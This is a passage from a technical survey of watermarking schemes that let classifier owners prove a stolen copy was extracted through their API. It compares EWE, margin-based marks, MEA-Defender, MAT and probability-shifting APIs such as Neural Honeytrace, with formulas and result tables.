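The owner then places the patch where the gradient of the soft nearest neighbour loss with respect to the pixels is largest, because changing the image there would most affect its entanglement with the target class. A patch in an area that already matters for recognising the sign is more likely to involve the features the network uses for its main task, whereas the network might easily learn to treat a patch in an empty corner as a special case.

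The training loss combines two aims:

total loss = cross-entropy − κ · (SNNL₁ + SNNL₂ + … + SNNL_L)

The cross-entropy term trains the network to predict the correct labels, with "80 km/h" counting as correct for the triggers. Each SNNL term measures how mixed the triggers and genuine target images are at one of the network's *L* layers, treating them as two groups even though they share a class label. The minus sign means that training increases the mixing. The weight κ sets how much the mixing counts, and too high a value lowers accuracy on the main task.

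A random batch of training images would contain few triggers or none, so there would be little to mix. EWE therefore alternates between two kinds of batch:

1. Ordinary batches contain images from the task's own training data, and the network trains on them with cross-entropy alone (κ = 0).
2. After a set number of ordinary batches comes a batch of triggers and target-class images, on which the network trains with the full loss.

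The ordinary batches keep the classifier accurate, and the mixed ones tie the watermark to the features of the target class. With the extra batches, training uses 1.5 to 2 times as much data as it would without a watermark. The owner does this extra training only once, and the API runs no slower afterwards.

### How the mark reaches the copy

Suppose a thief sends the marked classifier thousands of photographs of signs, none of which has a white square, and trains a copy on its answers. Why would the copy label a 50 km/h sign as "80 km/h" when the sign has a white square on it?

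The watermark survives partly because the copy has to learn features that identify 80 km/h signs. In the protected model, the same features respond to the triggers, so similar features in the copy may respond to them too. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a fresh network could learn to recognise 80 km/h signs with features that ignore the square.

*Neural Honeytrace* (2025) suggests how ordinary answers could pass the watermark to the thief's copy. Images that resemble triggers but don't contain one get a somewhat higher probability for the target class. For example, a 50 km/h sign with a bright reflection where the trigger's white square would go might get a probability of 0.15 for "80 km/h", when an unmarked model would give it 0.05. The predicted class is still "50 km/h", so neither the thief nor an honest customer sees an error. But a copy trained on thousands of such probabilities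 learns to associate brightness in that area with "80 km/h", strongly enough that a full white square changes the prediction. *Neural Honeytrace* reports these raised probabilities in a model with another entangled watermark, MEA-Defender, so this explanation is plausible for EWE, but the evidence is indirect.

If this explanation is right, hard labels should weaken the watermark badly, because they hide any change in probability that doesn't change the predicted class. The watermark would then affect only the labels of images close to a class boundary.

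### Results on extracted copies

Jia and colleagues tested EWE against a thief who has the owner's training inputs and knows the protected network's design. The thief sends those inputs to the API and trains a new network of the same design on the answers. This can produce an accurate copy without any unusual inputs, so there are no stray queries like those DFME makes to help the watermark carry over to the copy. But the identical design may help, because two networks of the same kind are more likely to develop similar features.

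The baseline network learned its triggers without the entanglement term. All figures exclude matches that an unmarked model would make by chance.

| Task | Watermark accuracy of copies, baseline | Watermark accuracy of copies, EWE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8% | 19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8% | 22% |

On digits, entanglement makes the difference between almost no watermark and a very strong one. On the two harder tasks it gains 11 and 14 percentage points, and about four triggers in five still fail to work on the copy. That can be enough for an owner who tests many triggers, because each match above the chance rate adds to the evidence. Jia and colleagues put the number of queries needed for a claim with 95% confidence at fewer than 100. (A later section explains how such calculations work.)

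Models watermarked with EWE lost 0.81 percentage points of test accuracy on average and about 3 in the worst case. In DAWN's own experiments, its wrong answers reduced accuracy for honest customers by at most 0.5 points, so EWE doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy less than DAWN.

The survival figures are less certain than they appear in the table. In later tests by other groups on CIFAR-10, *T2S* reports 0.6% survival in copies made from hard labels, while *Class-feature Watermark* reports more than 99%. A later section compares these results.

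### Attempts to remove or evade the mark

A thief who suspects a watermark can modify the copied model before releasing it. Jia and colleagues tried several such attacks on EWE.

One of the attacks was pruning, which deletes the neurons that are least active on ordinary inputs, usually with some further training to restore accuracy. It is a natural attack on an ordinary trigger set, because the neurons that hold the watermark contribute little to the main task. In an entangled model, the triggers activate neurons that the main task also depends on, so pruning couldn't remove the watermark without a serious loss of accuracy.

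Neural Cleanse, a method for detecting backdoors, did not expose EWE's watermark. For each class, the method searches for the smallest patch that makes a network assign images from all other classes to that class. An unusually small patch suggests a backdoor. Neural Cleanse may have missed the watermark partly because EWE trains its patch to work on images from a single source class, not all of them.

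A thief who knows how EWE works can try to separate the triggers from the target class while training the copy, but has to guess which two classes the owner chose. A right guess weakened the watermark considerably, while a wrong one left it usable. With ten classes there are 90 possible ordered pairs, and with 100 classes there are 9,900. The thief also has no trigger set to check a guess against. Keeping the class pair secret is therefore an important part of EWE's protection, and an owner who used the same pair for several products would put all of them at risk if it leaked.

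Finally, the thief can leave the watermark in the copy and try to hide it from the owner by adding a filter that detects unusual inputs and refuses to answer them normally. The filters that Jia and colleagues tested caught over 90% of the triggers. But they also caught many ordinary inputs, which reduced the accuracy of the thief's service by 7 to 9 percentage points. That loss would matter more to a service that competes on accuracy than to one that competes mainly on price.

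These tests cover the attacks that Jia and colleagues thought of. Other researchers have since designed attacks that do remove EWE's watermark, which a later section describes.

### Residual networks and large numbers of classes

EWE's largest loss of accuracy, about 3 points, came with a residual network on Fashion-MNIST. Residual networks are a standard design for image classification, so the problem affects many commercial models. They consist of blocks, each with a shortcut around it, so a block that receives *x* outputs *x* + *g*(*x*), where *g* is the calculation the block has learned.

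The shortcut makes entanglement harder. In a plain network, a layer can make triggers and target images look alike by discarding whatever distinguishes them. In a residual network, the shortcut carries the difference forward to the next block even if *g* discards it. *g* can remove the difference only by learning to cancel it exactly, using the same parameters that serve the main task. If some of the difference remains, later layers can use it to handle the triggers separately, and extraction destroys a watermark that is handled separately.

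Having many classes also makes watermarking harder, because EWE ties the watermark to one target class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so the owner has fewer target images to mix with the triggers. Similarly, only about one in a hundred of the thief's queries shows the target class. The network also has to keep the target class distinct from 99 others while changing how it represents that class. The number of classes can't explain everything, though, because copies kept slightly more of the watermark on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

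Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the soft nearest neighbour loss rather than from entanglement itself. Xiao and colleagues point out that with this loss, training must adjust the temperature and the network together, which makes the balance between entanglement and accuracy hard to control. They compared it with a simpler loss that directly increases the cosine similarity between the average representations of triggers and ordinary inputs. They tested both losses with a residual network on CIFAR-10, using their own watermark with its invented class.

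| Entanglement method | Entanglement | Test accuracy of protected model | Watermark accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.19 | 93.7% | 57% |
| soft nearest neighbour loss | 0.85 | 90.1% | 73% |
| cosine similarity loss | 0.92 | 93.3% | 92% |

The soft nearest neighbour loss lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, close to the drop Jia and colleagues saw with their residual network. The cosine loss lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points and transferred more of the watermark to the copy. It is less restrictive because it aligns two averages and doesn't require individual triggers to lie among individual ordinary images. Xiao and colleagues did not use EWE's triggers in this comparison, so changing the loss might not improve EWE by the same amount.

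## Do marks made from the task's own data survive extraction better?

EWE's triggers carry a patch that customers' images don't contain, so its training has to tie the patch to ordinary features. Three later designs use triggers that resemble the task's own data: plain photographs, combinations of two photographs, and photographs that are hard to classify.

In *MEA-Defender*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2024) reason that a thief trains the copy to agree with the protected model on the thief's queries, which must resemble the task's data for the copy to be useful. If the triggers resemble that data too, the same training should make the copy agree with the protected model on the triggers. They apply this to outputs as well, so the protected model's outputs for triggers should look like its outputs for ordinary inputs.

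Such triggers are also harder for a thief to filter out. The filters that Jia and colleagues tried caught over 90% of EWE's triggers, while an anomaly detector flagged about 3% of MEA-Defender's.

But a mark made from the task's own data conflicts with the correctly labelled examples in the training set. If the trigger is a photograph of a horse labelled "ship", the thief's queries also return thousands of correctly labelled horses, from which the copy learns to label the trigger a horse too. An abstract picture labelled "automobile" avoids this conflict because it has no correct class.

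In *Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave wrong labels to 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a classifier on them in the ordinary way. The classifier returned all 100 false labels, but a copy returned none, although the copy's test accuracy was 90.6%. Taking triggers from the task's data is therefore not enough for a mark to survive extraction, and each of the three designs also changes how the owner trains the protected model.

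### Margin-based watermarking

An input's margin is its distance from the nearest point where the model's predicted class changes. Kim and colleagues' design widens the margins of the triggers.

Suppose each input is a single number between 0 and 1, with class A below 0.5 and class B above. The owner picks 0.56 as the trigger and labels it A, though it belongs to B. An ordinary network might fit this exception with a small island of A between 0.55 and 0.57, which gives the trigger a margin of 0.01. A thief who sends 0.50, 0.54, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.66 misses the island, so the copy puts its boundary near 0.5 and labels the trigger B.

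If the owner trains the network to keep the label A for everything within 0.08 of the trigger, region A extends to 0.64, and the thief's queries at 0.54, 0.58 and 0.62 all return A. The copy then puts its boundary between 0.62 and 0.66 and labels the trigger A, although the thief never sent it. To lose the watermark, the copy would also have to label ordinary queries differently from the protected model. However, honest customers now get wrong answers for every true B between 0.5 and 0.64.

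To widen the margin of an image, the owner looks for the small change that most threatens its false label, and trains the network to keep the label anyway:

1. Start with a trigger image *x* and its false label *y*′.
2. Work out how each pixel affects the loss for *y*′, and move every pixel by 1/255 of the brightness range in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Undo any part of the change that exceeds a limit ε, here 5/255 per pixel.
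4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been five rounds.
5. Train the network to give the altered image the label *y*′, alongside a batch of ordinary images.

Steps 2 to 4 are called projected gradient ascent: "ascent" because they raise the loss, and "projected" because of the limit. The full training loss is

total loss = *L*(ordinary images) + λ · average over triggers of max ℓ(*F*(*x* + δ), *y*′)

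where ℓ is the cross-entropy for one image, the maximum covers every change δ within the limit, and λ sets the weight of the watermark.

The sketch is too simple, because two different photographs nearly always differ by far more than 5/255 per pixel, so none of the thief's queries will fall inside a trigger's protected zone. The watermark must reach the copy through the network's features instead. In a small synthetic experiment, Kim and colleagues plotted a network's hidden layer. The trigger sat apart from both classes after ordinary training, but after margin training it sat among the genuine members of the class the owner had assigned it. A copy that learns to recognise those members is then likely to put the trigger in the same class. This is much like EWE's entanglement, but margin training achieves it without a loss that measures mixing.

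In the main tests, the owner gave a random false label to each of 100 images not used for ordinary training. The thief had the owner's training images and used the same network design, a 34-layer residual network.

| Model | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-10 watermark accuracy | CIFAR-100 test accuracy | CIFAR-100 watermark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model | 87.8% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
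| Copy from probability answers | 91.2% | 82% | 67.7% | 71% |
| Copy from hard labels | 91.9% | 51% | 70.7% | 40% |
| Copy from probability answers and true labels | 93.1% | 73% | 70.2% | 63% |

Even a 40% match rate is strong evidence here, because the chance rate on CIFAR-10 was zero. The chance rate is lower than the one in ten expected from random labels because an unmarked model gives most of the trigger images their true labels.

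The test accuracies are less encouraging for the owner, because in this experiment the watermark harmed the owner's model more than the thief's copies. A classifier with an ordinary trigger set scored 93.1% on CIFAR-10, so wide margins lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. The copies recovered most of that loss, which made them more accurate than the model they copied. This may be because the thief queried the model with the images it was trained on, which a network usually classifies correctly. Honest customers send new images, on which the damaged boundaries cause more errors.

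Kim and colleagues also checked whether the margins carried over, and estimated the average margin at about 6 brightness levels out of 255 in the protected model and 2 to 2.4 in the copies. In another test, they trained the copy on altered images that pushed the protected model towards other classes, and the copy returned 98% of the false labels. Both results support the idea that a copy inherits more of the watermark when it reproduces the boundaries more closely. Watermark accuracy fell from 82% to 32% when the thief used a different network design, the older and simpler VGG11.

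The random labels make the trigger set hard to guess. With nine possible false labels for each of 100 images, there are more than 10⁹⁵ combinations. But the owner can't add triggers freely, because sets of more than 100 lowered test accuracy. Test accuracy also fell when the triggers were averages of several photographs, to 79% with two photographs and 45% with five.

### MEA-Defender

MEA-Defender also mixes photographs, but it always takes them from the same two classes. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the source classes were automobile and airplane, and the owner labelled the combinations "bird". Customers who send ordinary pictures of cars or airplanes should still get correct answers, because only the combination activates the watermark.

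Lv and colleagues describe four ways to combine two images. The owner can paste one into half of the other, average their pixels, interleave vertical stripes from both, or blend them with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Watermark accuracy in copied models was 72% to 78% with the first three methods and 61% with the autoencoder. The researchers suspect that the autoencoder adds noise unrelated to the task.

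The training loss has three parts:

total loss = α₁ · *L*(utility) + α₂ · *L*(watermark) + α₃ · *L*(evasion)

The utility loss is the ordinary loss on the main task. The watermark loss combines two terms. A verification term trains the model to call the combined images birds. A combination term keeps the model's outputs for those images close to its outputs for real cars and airplanes:

*L*(combination) = KL(*F*(trigger), *F*(car)) + KL(*F*(trigger), *F*(airplane))

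KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*q*ₖ), which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The two terms conflict because a car's output gives the highest probability to "automobile", while the trigger's must give it to "bird". A compromise might give the trigger 0.5 for bird and 0.25 each for automobile and airplane.

The evasion loss reduces accidental activation. Without it, the model also labeled about half of all other car–airplane mixtures as birds, even those combined in a different way. A thief who experimented with mixtures could have noticed this. The owner therefore adds such mixtures to the training data, labeled "automobile" or "airplane", which reduced false activations to about 5%.

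Fixed weights did not balance these aims well, so Lv and colleagues recalculate them during training with the multiple-gradient descent algorithm. Each loss has a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters to raise that loss. The algorithm chooses positive weights that add up to one and minimize the length of the weighted sum of the gradients. A small step in the direction opposite to that sum lowers all the losses at once, if any small step can.

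An experiment on CIFAR-10 separates the effect of the trigger images from that of the training:

| Terms in the watermark loss | Watermark accuracy of protected model | Watermark accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|
| Combination only | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Verification only | 80.8% | 27.0% |
| Both | 100% | 76.2% |

The triggers were car–airplane combinations throughout. With the verification term alone, which is close to ordinary trigger-set training, only about a quarter of them worked on the copy. Most of the triggers' survival is due to the combination term. Lv and colleagues plotted the protected model's output features and found that the triggers had merged with the real birds and lay about equally far from the cars and the airplanes. A thief who sends pictures of birds therefore teaches the copy to associate the triggers' features with "bird".

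The main tests covered more kinds of data than those in most watermark papers. All the protected models had a watermark accuracy of 100%. On CIFAR-10, their copies had a watermark accuracy between 84% and 98%, depending on the extraction attack, with the highest under KnockOff. Copies averaged 84% on a face-recognition task with 1,283 people. Copies of a news article classifier had 73%, and copies of a spoken command classifier had 68%. The scheme also worked on encoders, which turn images into lists of features without assigning classes. Their copies had 71% to 93%.

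On CIFAR-10, the copies' watermark scores ranged from 55% to 76%, depending on the thief's network design. All of them would exceed the 30% threshold that Lv and colleagues set for a claim. They chose 30% because false watermarks never scored higher on the 200 unmarked and 200 marked models they tested.

Mei and colleagues question how stable the results are. When they ran the released code, they got lower survival than most of the published values. They also point to CIFAR-10 figures of 84% and 71% in different parts of the paper, but this is weaker evidence because the two figures come from different network designs. Results also vary for copies with the same design as the protected model, with 84% in one experiment and 76% in another.

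### MAT

*Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features* (Li, Maharana and Guo, 2024) describes a scheme called MAT, which builds its watermark from photographs that already show features of two classes. The name comes from "multi-view data", meaning images that a network could recognise by more than one feature. The paper's example is a horse with the colouring of a dog. If the owner labels it "dog", the network can fit that label most easily by relying more on colour. The copy then learns to rely on colour too, from real dogs of that colour in the thief's queries, and classifies the horse as a dog.

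Li and colleagues support this with a simple linear model in which each class has one feature. The model multiplies each feature by a weight to get a score for that class. To use invented numbers, suppose the trigger is 0.45 dog and 0.55 horse. With a weight of 3 for both, the scores are 1.35 for dog and 1.65 for horse, so the model predicts "horse". Raising the dog weight to 4 raises the dog score to 1.80, above the horse score of 1.65, and the prediction changes to "dog".

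The thief can pick up this change from ordinary pictures. With weights of 4 and 3, the network gives a plain dog a probability of 0.98 and a plain horse 0.95. A copy that reproduces both probabilities has the same weights and so gives the same wrong answer on the trigger. With hard labels, the thief sees only "dog" and "horse", which many other pairs of weights would also produce.

The choice of image also matters. If the trigger were 0.2 dog and 0.8 horse, the dog weight would have to be more than four times the horse weight, which would distort many ordinary answers.

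MAT finds suitable images automatically:

1. The owner trains an unmarked classifier on the task's data.
2. For each training image, the owner subtracts the score of the true class from the highest score of any other class. These scores, called logits, are the network's outputs before it turns them into probabilities.
3. The 100 images with the largest result become the trigger set. They are the ones for which a wrong class comes closest to winning, or wins.
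4. Each trigger's new label is that rival class.
5. The owner trains the protected model on the remaining images and the triggers, with an added term that moves each trigger's features towards the average for its new class.

The training loss is

total loss = *L*(ordinary images) + *L*(triggers) + α · average over triggers of ‖*f*(*x*) − *f̄*(*y*′)‖

where *f*(*x*) is the network's internal representation of the trigger and *f̄*(*y*′) is the average representation of images in the new class, taken from the previous pass through the data. Without the last term, called the feature regulariser, the network could still treat a trigger as an isolated exception.

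On CIFAR-10, MAT's choice of images and its choice of labels both mattered. Copies matched 74% of the labels on MAT's triggers, but only 12% when the owner picked images at random and 1% when the owner picked the images the classifier was most confident about. With MAT's images but random false labels, copies matched 32%.

Li and colleagues split each training set in half between the owner and the thief, so the thief had similar images but not the same ones. They tested margin-based watermarking under the same conditions.

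| Task | Design | Test accuracy of protected model | Watermark accuracy of copy, probability answers | Watermark accuracy of copy, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Margin-based | 83.8% | 46% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAT | 87.9% | 74% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Margin-based | 61.0% | 11% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | MAT | 61.2% | 77% | 9% |
| ImageNet | Margin-based | 70.1% | 9% | 1% |
| ImageNet | MAT | 76.3% | 82% | 6% |

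The hard-label results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet mean little because extraction failed on both tasks, with the copies reaching test accuracies of only about 15% and 6%.

MAT's lead on CIFAR-10 also needs a correction for chance, because an unmarked model may call a photograph a dog anyway if it looks partly like one. Li and colleagues test each copy against an unmarked model and report a p-value, the probability of so large a difference if the two models behaved alike. With probability answers, the p-value is about 10⁻¹¹ for MAT's 74% and about 10⁻¹⁴ for the margin-based design's 46%, so the lower figure is the stronger evidence. MAT's p-values on CIFAR-10 imply that the unmarked model matched roughly 30% of the triggers. MAT's advantage over chance is then about 44 percentage points, no better than the margin-based design's. On CIFAR-100, MAT is clearly ahead even after this correction,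 with a p-value of 10⁻²⁰ against 10⁻³.

The supply of ambiguous photographs is limited too. Doubling the trigger set from 100 to 200 raised matches only from 75 to 88. The regulariser also lowered the protected model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.7% to 87.9%. Leaving it out avoids that loss, but copies made with probability answers then have a match rate of 52%, which is closer to chance.

### What the designs assume about the thief

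The three papers give the thief different queries, so their headline figures are not directly comparable.

| | Margin-based | MEA-Defender | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief's queries in the main CIFAR-10 test | the owner's training images | CIFAR-10 images | similar images the owner didn't use |
| Copies from probability answers | 82% | 84–98% | 74% |
| Copies from hard labels | 51% | watermark lost | 56% |
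| Unmarked models | 0% | about 1%, in a test by Xiao and colleagues | roughly 30%, inferred from p-values |

Kim and colleagues regard a thief with the owner's training data as the strongest opponent, while Li and colleagues argue that margin-based watermarking depends on the thief having that data. The evidence conflicts. When Kim and colleagues' thief queried the CIFAR-10 classifier with photographs of house numbers, the copy kept a watermark accuracy of 72%, though it classified only 64% of test images correctly. Li and colleagues measured a watermark accuracy of 39% with the same kind of queries, but they used a smaller network and half the training data, which may account for some of the difference.

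MEA-Defender's watermark depends less on the attacker's queries than the paper's reasoning suggests. Copies made with images from CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet had watermark rates of 96% to 98%. The rate was still 65% with Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, although that copy was nearly useless at the main task. The protected model's probabilities apparently reveal the watermark on many kinds of image, including ones that look nothing like a car–airplane combination.

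All three designs work better when the API returns probabilities. Lv and colleagues state that MEA-Defender does not survive extraction with hard labels. They add that hard-label attacks produce worse copies. This is often true, but in Kim and colleagues' tests the hard-label copies were slightly more accurate than those made from probabilities alone. Even if the API returns probabilities, an owner can't count on the thief using them, since the thief can keep only the most probable class.

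Xiao and colleagues later confirmed that MEA-Defender survives in copies, but found that margin-based watermarks matched there only at the rate expected by chance. In *Neural Honeytrace*, MEA-Defender's watermark accuracy in hard-label copies ranged from 2% to 98% depending on the task and the attack, so Lv and colleagues' admission doesn't hold in every case. Neither comparison includes MAT, so its figures rest on its own paper. A later section compares these tests in detail.

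### Does the resemblance itself help?

The most direct test, by Mei and colleagues, found the opposite of what Lv and colleagues' argument predicts. They trained classifiers with two kinds of trigger and no special loss, then copied them with KnockOff, using the probabilities the classifiers returned. On CIFAR-10, watermark accuracy in the copies was 52% for triggers from outside the task's data and 31% for triggers that combined two of the task's own classes. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 53% and 22%.

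One possible reason is the contradiction described at the start of this section. A copy that has learned to recognise cars and airplanes will tend to label a combination of the two as one or the other, instead of giving it the owner's label. The copy has learned nothing comparable that would conflict with the owner's label for an outside image. Chance may also explain part of the outside images' score, as it may have for the house-number triggers described earlier.

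In the trigger tests in *Neural Honeytrace*, by contrast, marks made from the task's own data survived better. Averaged over ten extraction attacks on CIFAR-10, watermark accuracy in the copies was 59% for combined images, 38% for white patches and 25% for a distinctive object such as a logo. But this advantage comes from the scheme's design, which the next section describes. The API changes its answers according to how closely a query resembles the triggers. Ordinary queries resemble a combination of ordinary images more than they resemble a logo, so the answers to them carry more of the watermark into the copy.

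Mei and colleagues also trained the protected model against a simulated extraction attack, adjusting it until the simulated copy learned the triggers. Both kinds of trigger then reached at least 94% watermark accuracy in real copies on both datasets. The training method mattered far more than the source of the triggers.

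## Can an API carry a watermark through shifted probabilities or flipped labels, without retraining?

EWE, margin-based watermarking, MEA-Defender and MAT all change how the owner trains the protected model. An owner whose classifier is already in service would have to retrain it to add the watermark, and retrain it again to replace a watermark that leaked. DAWN requires no retraining, but the owner can test a suspect model only with the exact images that the thief sent to the API.

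An API can also slightly alter many of its replies according to a secret rule. A copy trained on those replies learns the rule along with the task, and the owner can then test for the rule using inputs the thief never sent.

### Moving probability between classes

An early scheme of this kind, *DynaMarks*, is for classifiers that run on customers' own devices, where the owner never sees the queries and can't keep a list of marked answers. The device handles each prediction as follows:

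1. It checks whether the highest probability lies in a secret range, which was 0.9 to 1 in the experiments.
2. If so, it draws a random amount, here between 0.01 and 0.19.
3. It picks a class at random, using secret weights that depend on the predicted class. With ten classes, one class had a weight of 2/11 and the other nine had 1/11 each.
4. It moves the drawn amount of probability from the predicted class to the class it picked.

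The watermark might change a reply of cat 0.95, dog 0.03 and fox 0.02 to cat 0.83, dog 0.03 and fox 0.14. With these settings the predicted class never changes, because the top class keeps a probability of at least 0.71. Each of the three classifiers in the experiments had exactly the same test accuracy with and without the watermark.

For the same reason, the scheme works only if the API returns probabilities. Hard labels would be identical with and without the watermark, so a thief who receives probabilities can remove it by keeping only the top class.

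The owner needs probabilities from the suspect too. The test sends labelled images to the suspect, to the original classifier and to the altered version. For every pair of classes, the owner collects one set of probabilities from each model (for instance, the fox probabilities for all pictures of cats) and compares the sets using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Adding up the divergences gives two distances, and the verdict depends on their ratio:

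η = distance from suspect to original / distance from suspect to altered version

A value above 1 means the suspect is closer to the altered version. Copies with a different network design from the protected model scored 1.64 to 2.57. When the thief sent every image 100 times and averaged the replies, copies scored 1.80 to 2.56. Averaging doesn't help the thief because the shifts always take probability away from the winning class, so the average probability for that class is still about 0.1 too low.

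The experiments include only three independently trained models, one for each dataset, which scored 0.19 to 0.58. The watermark mostly makes confident predictions slightly less confident, and many people deliberately train classifiers to do the same. Label smoothing, for example, replaces the target probability of 1 with something like 0.9 and shares the rest among the other classes. An independently trained model that used such a method might also score above 1, but the experiments don't include one.

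### Hiding a wave in the probabilities

A more distinctive pattern would be harder to produce by accident. Charette, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation*, use a cosine wave. A secret projection turns each input *x* into a single number *p*(*x*), and the probability *q* of one target class becomes

(*q* + ε(1 + cos(*f* · *p*(*x*)))) / (1 + 2ε)

where *f* is a secret frequency and ε sets the height of the wave. The owner plots the suspect's probability for the target class against *p*(*x*) and checks for a peak at *f* in the frequency spectrum.

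The wave defends against thieves who average the answers of several companies' classifiers. Averaging eight classifiers reduces the wave to an eighth of its height but leaves its frequency unchanged. Charette and colleagues needed about 100 queries to detect it in a copy made from one classifier and 1,000 in a copy made from eight. But they train the protected model with the wave in place to limit the loss of accuracy, so an owner who adopts their scheme has to retrain.

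Zhao, Li and Wang (2022), in *Distillation-Resistant Watermarking for Model Protection in NLP*, add the wave to the probabilities from already trained text classifiers, and also to hard labels. For half of all inputs, the API draws the label at random from the altered probabilities instead of returning the most probable class. If the wave raises the probability of "negative" from 0.30 to 0.40 for some film reviews in that half, the API labels about 40% of them negative. The wave is visible only in the average over many labels.

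The researchers made ten copies of each of four classifiers, once from probabilities and once from sampled labels. In every copy, the peak was at least 16 times as strong as the background. In models that had not learned from marked answers, it never reached 5 times the background.

Sampling makes the API less accurate, even without a wave. Suppose a classifier is 90% sure of its answers and right 90% of the time. A label drawn from its probabilities is right only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 88.4%, while the other three tasks lost 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. If the API returns probabilities, a thief can erase the watermark by taking the top class. Zhao and colleagues concede this, so they recommend returning labels.

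### How Neural Honeytrace alters a reply

*Neural Honeytrace* also shifts probabilities and flips labels, but the size of the change depends on how closely the query resembles a trigger. The copy then learns to give the owner's label to the triggers themselves, as it would with EWE, although the owner never trains the protected model on them.

1. The owner draws triggers from a pool. By default, each one joins parts of two images from two source classes, much like MEA-Defender's, and the owner chooses a target class for all of them.
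2. For each query *x*, the API takes the features *f*(*x*) from the classifier's last hidden layer and computes a similarity *s* = *d* − (average over triggers *w* of ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*w*)‖²). The constant *d* was between 0.85 and 1.05 in the experiments.
3. The API blends two sets of logits, the scores behind the probabilities. The reference logits, which come from a genuine image of the target class, get a weight of *s*², and the query's own logits get 1 − *s*².
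4. With probability *s*³, the API discards the blend and sends the reference logits with a little noise. This is the label flip.

If the classifier is at least 95% confident, the API replaces *s* with *s*² before steps 3 and 4, which makes both changes smaller. The owner can also adjust the exponents in steps 3 and 4, together with *d*, until accuracy on a test set is acceptable.

In an example with three classes and invented logits, the triggers join half a cat to half a dog, and the target class is "fox". A customer sends a photograph of a dog whose average squared distance from the triggers is 0.25. With *d* = 0.85, the similarity is 0.6, so the reference logits get a weight of 0.36.

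| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits for the photograph | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Reference logits | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Blended logits | 0.64 | 2.56 | 1.80 |
| Probabilities before blending | 0.047 | 0.936 | 0.017 |
| Probabilities after blending | 0.091 | 0.619 | 0.290 |

The chance of a flip is 0.6³, or about 22%. Otherwise the API returns the blended reply, in which "dog" still has the highest probability but "fox" has 17 times its original probability.

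None of this requires extra training, but the API must read the hidden features and compute the similarity for every query. *Neural Honeytrace* reports that this is a smaller share of the total computation on more complex data. The similarity can take very little computation, because the average squared distance to a set of points equals the squared distance to their mean plus a constant. The owner can compute the mean once, and the API then makes one comparison per query, however many triggers there are.

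### Why the flips get through hard labels

If this API returned only hard labels, blending alone would not affect the label of the dog in the example. The flips would, though only across many queries. Suppose a thief sends 1,000 dog photographs at each of four levels of similarity, all with the same original logits as before:

| Similarity to the triggers | Fox probability after blending | Photographs labelled "fox", out of 1,000 |
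|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | about 8 |
| 0.4 | 0.07 | about 64 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | about 216 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 1,000 |

In the last row, blending is enough to make "fox" win every time. In the other rows, only the flips produce the label.

When similar training images have different labels, a copy minimises its cross-entropy loss by giving each label a probability equal to its share of those images. For dogs at a similarity of 0.6, the best probability for "fox" is therefore about 0.22. To fit all four groups, the copy has to learn that "fox" becomes more likely as a picture looks more like a cat–dog combination. A real trigger resembles such a combination more than almost any customer's photograph does, so the copy labels it a fox.

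*Neural Honeytrace* uses information theory to argue for flipping labels. It compares the watermark's entropy, a measure of how much information it contains, with the most that one reply can hold. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with EWE, a query's similarity to the trigger, rounded to two decimals, has an entropy of about 4.98, and the correct class has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.3. A reply that gives probabilities rounded to two decimals can hold about 11.74, enough for both. A hard label can hold only 2.3, all of which the class needs, so each label can convey either the class or the watermark. Flipping uses most labels for the class and a few for the watermark.

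The argument explains the design well but is less useful for predicting which watermarks will fail. It covers only one reply at a time, while a thief collects tens of thousands. MEA-Defender never flips labels, yet in the paper's own tests one copy trained on hard labels had a watermark accuracy of 98%.

### How much of the watermark copies keep

The tests used four image classifiers and 50,000 queries per attack. Besides copying the replies as they came, the simulated thieves tried several ways of getting around a watermark:

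- S4L also trains the copy to recognise how far an image has been rotated, so that it learns from the images as well as from the API's replies.
- Smoothing averages the replies to three altered versions of each image.
- D-DAE trains a second network to turn altered replies back into the originals.
- p-Bayes estimates the original reply from a table of known originals and their altered forms.

The table gives the copies' watermark accuracy, counting only triggers that unmarked models classify differently. CUB-200 is the collection of 200 bird species.

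| Queries | Thief's method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnockOff | plain copying | 65.0% | 52.4% | 59.6% | 52.8% |
| KnockOff | S4L | 71.8% | 61.8% | 47.4% | 53.8% |
| KnockOff | smoothing | 68.8% | 76.4% | 33.4% | 34.2% |
| KnockOff | D-DAE | 77.4% | 29.6% | 39.6% | 40.8% |
| KnockOff | p-Bayes | 53.2% | 32.6% | 22.2% | 25.6% |
| KnockOff | hard labels only | 47.8% | 76.4% | 38.6% | 46.4% |
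| PRADA | plain copying | 53.6% | 71.6% | 48.8% | 56.2% |
| PRADA | D-DAE | 62.6% | 29.8% | 46.2% | 47.6% |
| PRADA | p-Bayes | 36.6% | 65.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| PRADA | hard labels only | 49.2% | 59.8% | 45.0% | 45.4% |

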